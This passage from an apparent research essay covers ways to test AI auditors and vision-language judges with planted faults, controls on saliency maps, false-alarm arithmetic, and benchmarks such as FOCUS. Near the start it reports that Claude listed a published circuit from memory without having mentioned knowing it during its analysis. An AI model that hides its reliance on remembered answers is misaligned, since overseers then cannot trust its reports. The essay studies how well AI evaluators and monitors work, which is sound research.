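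The published descriptions are not always right either. Earlier researchers labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the word just before the current one. In 150 examples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases. That is probably far above chance, so the label has some basis. But an agent that gave a more accurate description could lose marks because it didn't match the label.

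The agent may also have known some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude directly about the circuit for the Mary and John task, it listed the heads and their roles from memory, and GPT-5 showed signs of knowing them too. Claude hadn't mentioned knowing the circuit during the analysis, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper, so the problem would have been easy to overlook. In another task, Claude guessed an algorithm much like the published one without running any experiments.

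To see whether the evidence mattered at all, the researchers mixed each result *r* with a shuffled copy of itself:

$$r_{\text{noisy}} = (1-\alpha)\,r + \alpha\, r_{\text{shuffled}}$$

The agent's accuracy hardly changed up to an α of 0.7 and then fell substantially, so memory can't account for all of its success. The flat range is harder to interpret because the attention pattern may still be recognisable through the noise. If a head gives 0.8 of its attention to one word, that word still has at least 0.24 at α = 0.7.

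Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They swap two parts of each pair of heads separately, the part that determines where a head attends (KQ) and the part that determines what it passes on (OV). The distance between the heads is

$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

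The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the swap changed the next-token probabilities. If the agent has grouped the heads correctly, heads in one group should be closer to each other than to heads in other groups. A silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. On the five tasks with reported scores, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random groups between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's groups between −0.13 and 0.07 on average.

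This is an improvement because it makes the model's behaviour the standard. But it scores only the grouping, so an agent that grouped the right heads and described their job wrongly would score the same as one that described it correctly. Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

### Separating plausible from faithful

A better test needs cases in which the plausible verdict and the right verdict differ. Suppose we have two cat classifiers, one that relies on whiskers and one that relies on the red dot. Every test photograph shows both, and each answer comes with one of two explanations:

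| | "It has whiskers" | "There is a red dot in the corner" |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier relies on whiskers | Plausible and faithful | Implausible and unfaithful |
| Classifier relies on the dot | Plausible but unfaithful | Implausible but faithful |

Both explanations are true of every photograph, so an auditor can't tell the rows apart by checking the text against the picture. The bottom row is decisive because an auditor that accepts whatever sounds sensible will get both verdicts wrong there, accepting the whiskers explanation and rejecting the one about the dot.

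Let *a* be the share of explanations in a cell that the auditor accepts as faithful. The first subscript is F for faithful or U for unfaithful, and the second is P for plausible or I for implausible. The effects of faithfulness and plausibility on the verdict are

$$E_{\text{faith}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{FP}-a_{UP}) + (a_{FI}-a_{UI})\big], \qquad E_{\text{plaus}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{FP}-a_{FI}) + (a_{UP}-a_{UI})\big]$$

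A perfect auditor has an *E*_faith of 1 and an *E*_plaus of 0. An auditor that judges by plausibility alone has the reverse values.

The cells should also be the same size. With 25 cases in each, the plausibility auditor gets 50 of 100 right, no better than guessing. With 45 cases in each cell of the top row and 5 in each cell of the bottom row, it gets 90 right.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* examined a benchmark in which vision-language judges choose the better of two answers about an image. Several judges were right more than 65 per cent of the time, and removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only one percentage point. The more informative answer was the worse one in 32 per cent of the comparisons. When the researchers raised that share to 50 per cent, accuracy fell to about 55 per cent.

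### Planting a fault and confirming it

To fill the cells, the researcher has to know what each classifier relies on. A classifier trained on marked photographs may still ignore the mark, so the researcher should run the dot edits described earlier, with the control patch, on each classifier. A classifier belongs in the bottom row only if the dot changes its answers. Classifiers that respond to both the dot and the face need a separate group, because an explanation citing either one would be partly faithful.

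Measuring false alarms also requires classifiers without the fault, which SAIA's benchmark lacked. The auditor should see the same dotted photographs for both kinds of classifier. Otherwise, it could succeed by spotting dots without learning anything about the classifiers.

File names, case order and prompt wording must not reveal which classifiers have the fault. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) sets a good example in a different field, where auditors look for corrupted claims in records of automated research. Each run starts in a fresh environment with no network access or memory. A program compares the claim numbers the auditor reports with a list of the corrupted ones, so no other model has to judge the auditor's answers.

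The same procedure would work for a vision-language model. A researcher could train the model on questions whose answers correlate with a mark in the picture, confirm that the mark changes its answers, and pair those answers with explanations, some that mention the mark and some that don't.

### Changing the map

An auditor may pass this test without using the attention map. To check, the researcher can repeat every case with the true map, no map, a map from another photograph, and a map from a copy of the audited model with random weights, keeping everything else the same. If the verdicts don't change, the auditor isn't using the map.

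The condition without a map shows what the auditor can do from background knowledge, which matters because many planted faults are well known. In Waterbirds, a popular test set, researchers paste birds onto backgrounds of land or water. A model trained on descriptions of it may well flag the background as a likely fault before receiving any evidence. This would be the same problem as Claude's memory of the published circuit.

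A saliency map from another photograph usually highlights the wrong places, so an auditor that approves of it is probably rewarding any tidy-looking map. A map from a model with random weights is harder to reject because, with some saliency methods, it still traces the object in the photograph. An auditor that approves of it as readily as the true map is judging the map by the photograph alone. If the maps barely differ, though, neither result shows a flaw in the auditor, because the maps don't contain the information needed to tell them apart. Cai and colleagues applied the same logic to text when they gave judges vacuous and mismatched explanations.

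Researchers have used such controls with people. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), some participants saw a strong model's predictions with its own saliency maps, while others saw the same predictions with random maps or maps from a model that had learned a spurious cue. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), 1,150 people took part in experiments on predicting an image classifier's decisions. Participants who trained with a map that was not informative about the classifier predicted worse than those who trained with no map.

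However, a changed verdict does not prove that the auditor used the evidence. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 vision-language judges whether a phrase in a sentence, such as "kicked the bucket", was literal or figurative. The instructions said to ignore any picture. Adding a picture that matched the sentence's meaning changed 20.5 per cent of the labels, and a picture of the opposite meaning changed 19.4 per cent. The judges reacted to the presence of a picture but hardly to what it showed. When a judge gave different labels with the two pictures, the label moved towards the meaning shown only 37 per cent of the time.

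Agreement with people didn't reveal any of this, because changes for the better and for the worse cancelled out. It was 54.4 per cent without a picture, 53.7 per cent with a matching one and 54.7 per cent with a misleading one.

A test of maps should therefore check that verdicts change in the right direction. If the dot classifier's true map highlights the dot, swapping in the whiskers classifier's map of the same photograph should make the auditor less likely to report a fault. Running each case twice with the same map also helps. If 12 per cent of verdicts change on a repeat and 15 per cent change after a swap, the map's content probably has very little effect on the verdicts.

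### How many flags are right

Even a good result on planted faults can mean a disappointing audit, because faults are usually rarer in real material than in a test. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 cases have a fault, and that the auditor flags 80 per cent of the faulty cases and 20 per cent of the sound ones. It raises 40 correct flags and 190 false ones, so only 17 per cent of its flags are right. In general, with a share π of faulty cases, a detection rate *s* and a false-alarm rate *f*,

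$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

In a test with equal numbers of faulty and sound cases, 80 per cent of the same auditor's flags would be right. False-alarm rates can also be higher than the 20 per cent assumed here. In the red-dot test by Nguyen and colleagues, the auditor gave low scores to 28.7 per cent of the images from classifiers with no planted fault.

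The auditor in the example would still be useful for deciding where to look. Someone who checks the 230 flagged cases will find 40 of the 50 faults, and only 1.3 per cent of the other 770 cases are faulty. But if every flag is treated as a confirmed fault, about five in six will be wrong. For half of its flags to be right, the auditor would need a false-alarm rate of about 4.2 per cent.

The size of the test limits what anyone can conclude from it. If an auditor catches a share *p̂* of *n* planted faults, the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95 per cent range for its true detection rate:

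$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

If an auditor catches 80 of 100 faults, its true detection rate is probably between about 71 and 87 per cent, but if it catches 20 of 25, the range widens to about 61 to 91 per cent.

When faults are rare, testing an auditor on more sound cases is more useful than testing it on more faulty ones. In the example, varying the detection rate from 71 to 87 per cent changes the share of flags that are correct only from about 16 to 19 per cent. If the auditor flags 20 of 100 sound cases, the estimated range for its false-alarm rate is 13 to 29 per cent, and the share of correct flags could be anything from 13 to 24 per cent. To show that its false-alarm rate is below 4.2 per cent, an auditor would have to judge about 88 sound cases without a false alarm.

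These ranges assume the cases are independent. A hundred photographs from one dot classifier all test the same fault, so a researcher measuring how well an auditor detects faulty classifiers has to count each classifier as one case.

### A test with planted sounds

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) ran a test that follows much of this design. They audited sound classifiers rather than vision-language models or image classifiers, but the audit resembles the pipeline for attention maps.

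For each of five sounds, the researchers selected clips that naturally contained a second sound, such as applause with laughter. They trained one classifier on those clips and another on clips without the second sound. To confirm that a classifier had learned to rely on the second sound, they compared its recall, averaged over the target sound and everything else, on test clips with and without the second sound.

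To audit a classifier, a program silences short segments of a clip to find which ones affect the output, and keeps only the most important tenth. Six audio-language models describe what remains. A language model condenses each model's descriptions of 30 clips into five concepts, and a concept counts if at least three of the six models produced it.

| Planted pair | Recall with / without the second sound | Shortcut learned? | What the audit reported |
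|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.943 / 0.868 | Yes | "Laughter" |
| Car and male speech | 0.897 / 0.767 | Yes | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.847 / 0.579 | Yes | "Speaking" |
| Bird and wind | 0.889 / 0.713 | Yes | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog and clock | 0.791 / 0.797 | No | Nothing about a clock |

The dog classifier shows why confirmation matters. The audit didn't mention the clock, and without confirmation that would have counted as a miss, even though the classifier doesn't seem to have used the clock.

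The audit clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts. For the fourth, wind, it gave "Continuous Sound", which might lead someone to the wind if they listened to the clips. One of the six audio-language models, Audio Flamingo Next, identified the wind, but the audit discarded this correct answer because it requires three models to agree, a rule meant to filter out hallucinations.

Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but only six of their classifiers had no learned shortcut. By the same formula as before, zero false alarms out of six is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 39 per cent, and three detections out of four with a detection rate from 30 to 95 per cent.

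Their definition of success is also generous, because a sound classifier passed if the list of concepts included its target, whatever else it included. The list for the applause classifier trained without laughter included "Beep" and "Explosion". The researchers trace the beep to music that the silencing cut short, and the explosion to the captioning models mislabeling applause. Someone using the audit on an unfamiliar classifier wouldn't know that and might report either one as a shortcut.

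The controls also have a gap. The design suggests that each classifier was audited on its own kind of clip, so the classifiers trained without laughter were explained with clips that contained none. An audit that ignored the classifier and only described the clips would then report laughter for one and not for the other. The audit didn't report the clock that those clips contained, which is some evidence against this, although a ticking clock may be harder to hear than laughter. Auditing both applause classifiers on the same clips would settle whether the audit's reports depend on the classifier.

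### Four thousand planted errors

The largest test of this kind for vision-language models is FOCUS, a benchmark of over 4,000 outputs altered to plant errors, introduced in *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026). Part of it concerns generated images, and the rest consists of answers to questions about images and captions. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote good answers and then altered them, for example by turning a dalmatian into a labrador or adding a statue to a park. People reviewed every alteration, discarding those that were too obvious and setting aside harmless ones, such as paraphrases.

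The evaluators were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. With a simple prompt and one answer at a time, they gave the altered answer the same score as the original in 32 to 44 per cent of cases. Telling them which aspects to score reduced this to 25 to 33 per cent. When they saw both answers side by side, they failed to prefer the original in 12 to 23 per cent of cases. With the simple prompt and one image at a time, three of the four missed more than half of the errors in generated images.

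Khan and colleagues conclude that comparing two answers is the most reliable method. The harmless edits make me doubt this. The table shows how often each kind of edit affected Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdict on answers about images, calculated from the reported shares of unaffected verdicts:

| Method | Errors that affected the verdict | Harmless edits that affected it |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, simple prompt | 67.7% | 56.6% |
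| One answer, named aspects | 72.2% | 64.0% |
| Two answers, simple prompt | 86.9% | 85.4% |
| Two answers, named aspects | 88.4% | 87.3% |
| One answer with a reference answer | 84.9% | 82.7% |

Gemini reacted to harmless edits almost as often as to errors, and the difference was smallest when it compared two answers. In these comparisons, the other evaluators also had trouble telling errors from harmless edits, to different degrees. The best of them scored named aspects and reacted to 84.3 per cent of the errors and 77.8 per cent of the harmless edits. Another, given the simple prompt, reacted to 77.2 per cent of the errors and 87.2 per cent of the harmless edits. A benchmark without harmless edits would have made these models look like good error detectors, when they were often reacting only to a change in the text.

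The results for harmless edits may overstate how often the auditor makes false accusations. Some of these edits were originally meant to plant an error, so they may have made the answer slightly worse even though the annotators thought they deserved no penalty. A verdict can also change in the edited answer's favour, which isn't a false accusation. But the results for errors have a similar weakness, because any change from the original score counts as detection, even an increase.

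In ordinary use, an auditor has no original to compare against, so the figures for single answers are the relevant ones. Even those are optimistic, because FOCUS counts a drop in score from 9 to 8 as a detection, but someone who sees only the 8 has no reason to suspect an error.

The evaluators sometimes failed to lower the score even when their justification described an error. When Khan and colleagues had another model read the justifications, it caught a few more errors. More reasoning reduced misses for single answers about images but generally increased them for comparisons.

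Gemini wrote the original answers and the errors, and it was generally the best evaluator in comparisons. This may be because it is the strongest model or because it recognises its own writing. Testing with errors written by several models would help show which explanation is right.

FOCUS tests whether an auditor notices that an answer is wrong or doesn't match the image. It includes no explanations that are true of the image but unfaithful, so it can't supply cases for the decisive cells of the design above.

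### People and simpler methods

An auditor doesn't have to be perfect to be worth using, but it should do better than the alternatives, such as a person with the same evidence. *IKIWISI* (2025) tested people by mixing planted models with real ones. Participants rated each model's reliability using heat maps of how it had recognised objects, not attention maps. The median rating was 0.32 for models that answered at random and 0.73 for models that always gave the right answer. This shows that people can recognise extreme cases without an answer key, but a shortcut is much subtler than random answers.

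Explanations can easily reassure people, too. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) cites an earlier study in which highlighted words increased people's trust in a text classifier even when the highlights were random. Human auditors should therefore be tested on the same sound cases and false maps as a model.

The most useful comparison may be between people with and without the auditor's help. In the human study in *DiscoveryAgent*, every reviewer gets the same corrupted paper and code, and some can also consult an audit agent. If an auditor raises 190 false flags for every 40 correct ones, a reviewer might waste so much time checking the false ones that working alone would be better.

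A vision-language auditor should also beat methods that don't use a vision-language model. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) audit image classifiers with saliency maps and ordinary statistics in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*. They train two extra classifiers, one for the same task on balanced data and one to predict the suspected cue, such as the background behind a bird. If parts of the audited classifier's map resemble the cue classifier's map in ways that the balanced classifier's map doesn't explain, those regions suggest a shortcut.

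The researchers' program groups images with similar patterns and uses known mistakes in one half of the test images to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20 per cent contained substantially more than 20 per cent of the errors on all five datasets. To check that location matters, they weakened the classifiers' internal features at the suspected places, then at the same places in shuffled order. Shuffling mostly made no difference or did harm. Using the true locations, while also strengthening the features relevant to the task, usually narrowed the accuracy gap between groups of images.

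This method requires somebody to suspect the cue already and label it in thousands of images. With those labels, they could also compare accuracy on birds with and without water behind them, which would reveal most such shortcuts without any maps. The reason to use a vision-language auditor is that it might notice a cue nobody had thought to label. A fair comparison should therefore include faults that the simpler methods have no labels for, as well as some that they can find, to show what the second model adds.

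### Are planted faults too easy?

Critics can object that planted faults are unlike natural ones. The red dot is easy to map and appears in every cat photograph, whereas natural shortcuts can be faint, spread across the whole image or mixed with the right evidence. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), which discusses planting faults in procedures for checking benchmarks, calls the method clean but notes that it requires knowing which faults to plant. Planted faults therefore can't represent the ones nobody has imagined, which worry people most.

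I think the objection is largely right about an auditor that finds the red dot, because it may still miss a scanner's colour tint. But I think it is wrong about an auditor that misses the dot, because there is little reason to expect an auditor that fails an easy test to do better on harder material.

Experiments also favour strong faults because weak ones often don't take hold. In most of Achara and colleagues' datasets, 80 to 97 per cent of the training images followed the planted correlation. For Waterbirds, they raised the figure from 95 to 98 per cent because the classifier's accuracy barely differed between groups at the lower level. Requiring confirmation that a fault took hold favours strong faults further, since it excludes any fault whose effect is too small to measure.

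Researchers can reduce the problem by varying the difficulty. They can fade the dot in steps, move it around, or put it on fewer of the training images of cats, then report the detection rate at each level to show where the auditor begins to fail. *DiscoveryAgent* has language models grade each corruption as easy, medium or hard to find, although people or other auditors may not find the same corruptions hard. Bolaños and colleagues made their faults more realistic by using sounds that actually occur together.

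Researchers can also test an auditor on naturally occurring faults, without planting any. When the auditor flags a shortcut in an ordinary model, they can edit the suspected cue and see whether the model's answer changes. Doing this for a random sample of the flags gives an estimate of how many are right.

The same approach hardly works for missed faults. In the example with 1,000 cases, the 770 unflagged ones contain 10 faults. A random sample of 100 would include one or two of them on average, and the person checking each case would have to look for a cue without being told what it is. To estimate how much an auditor misses, researchers still depend on faults they planted themselves.
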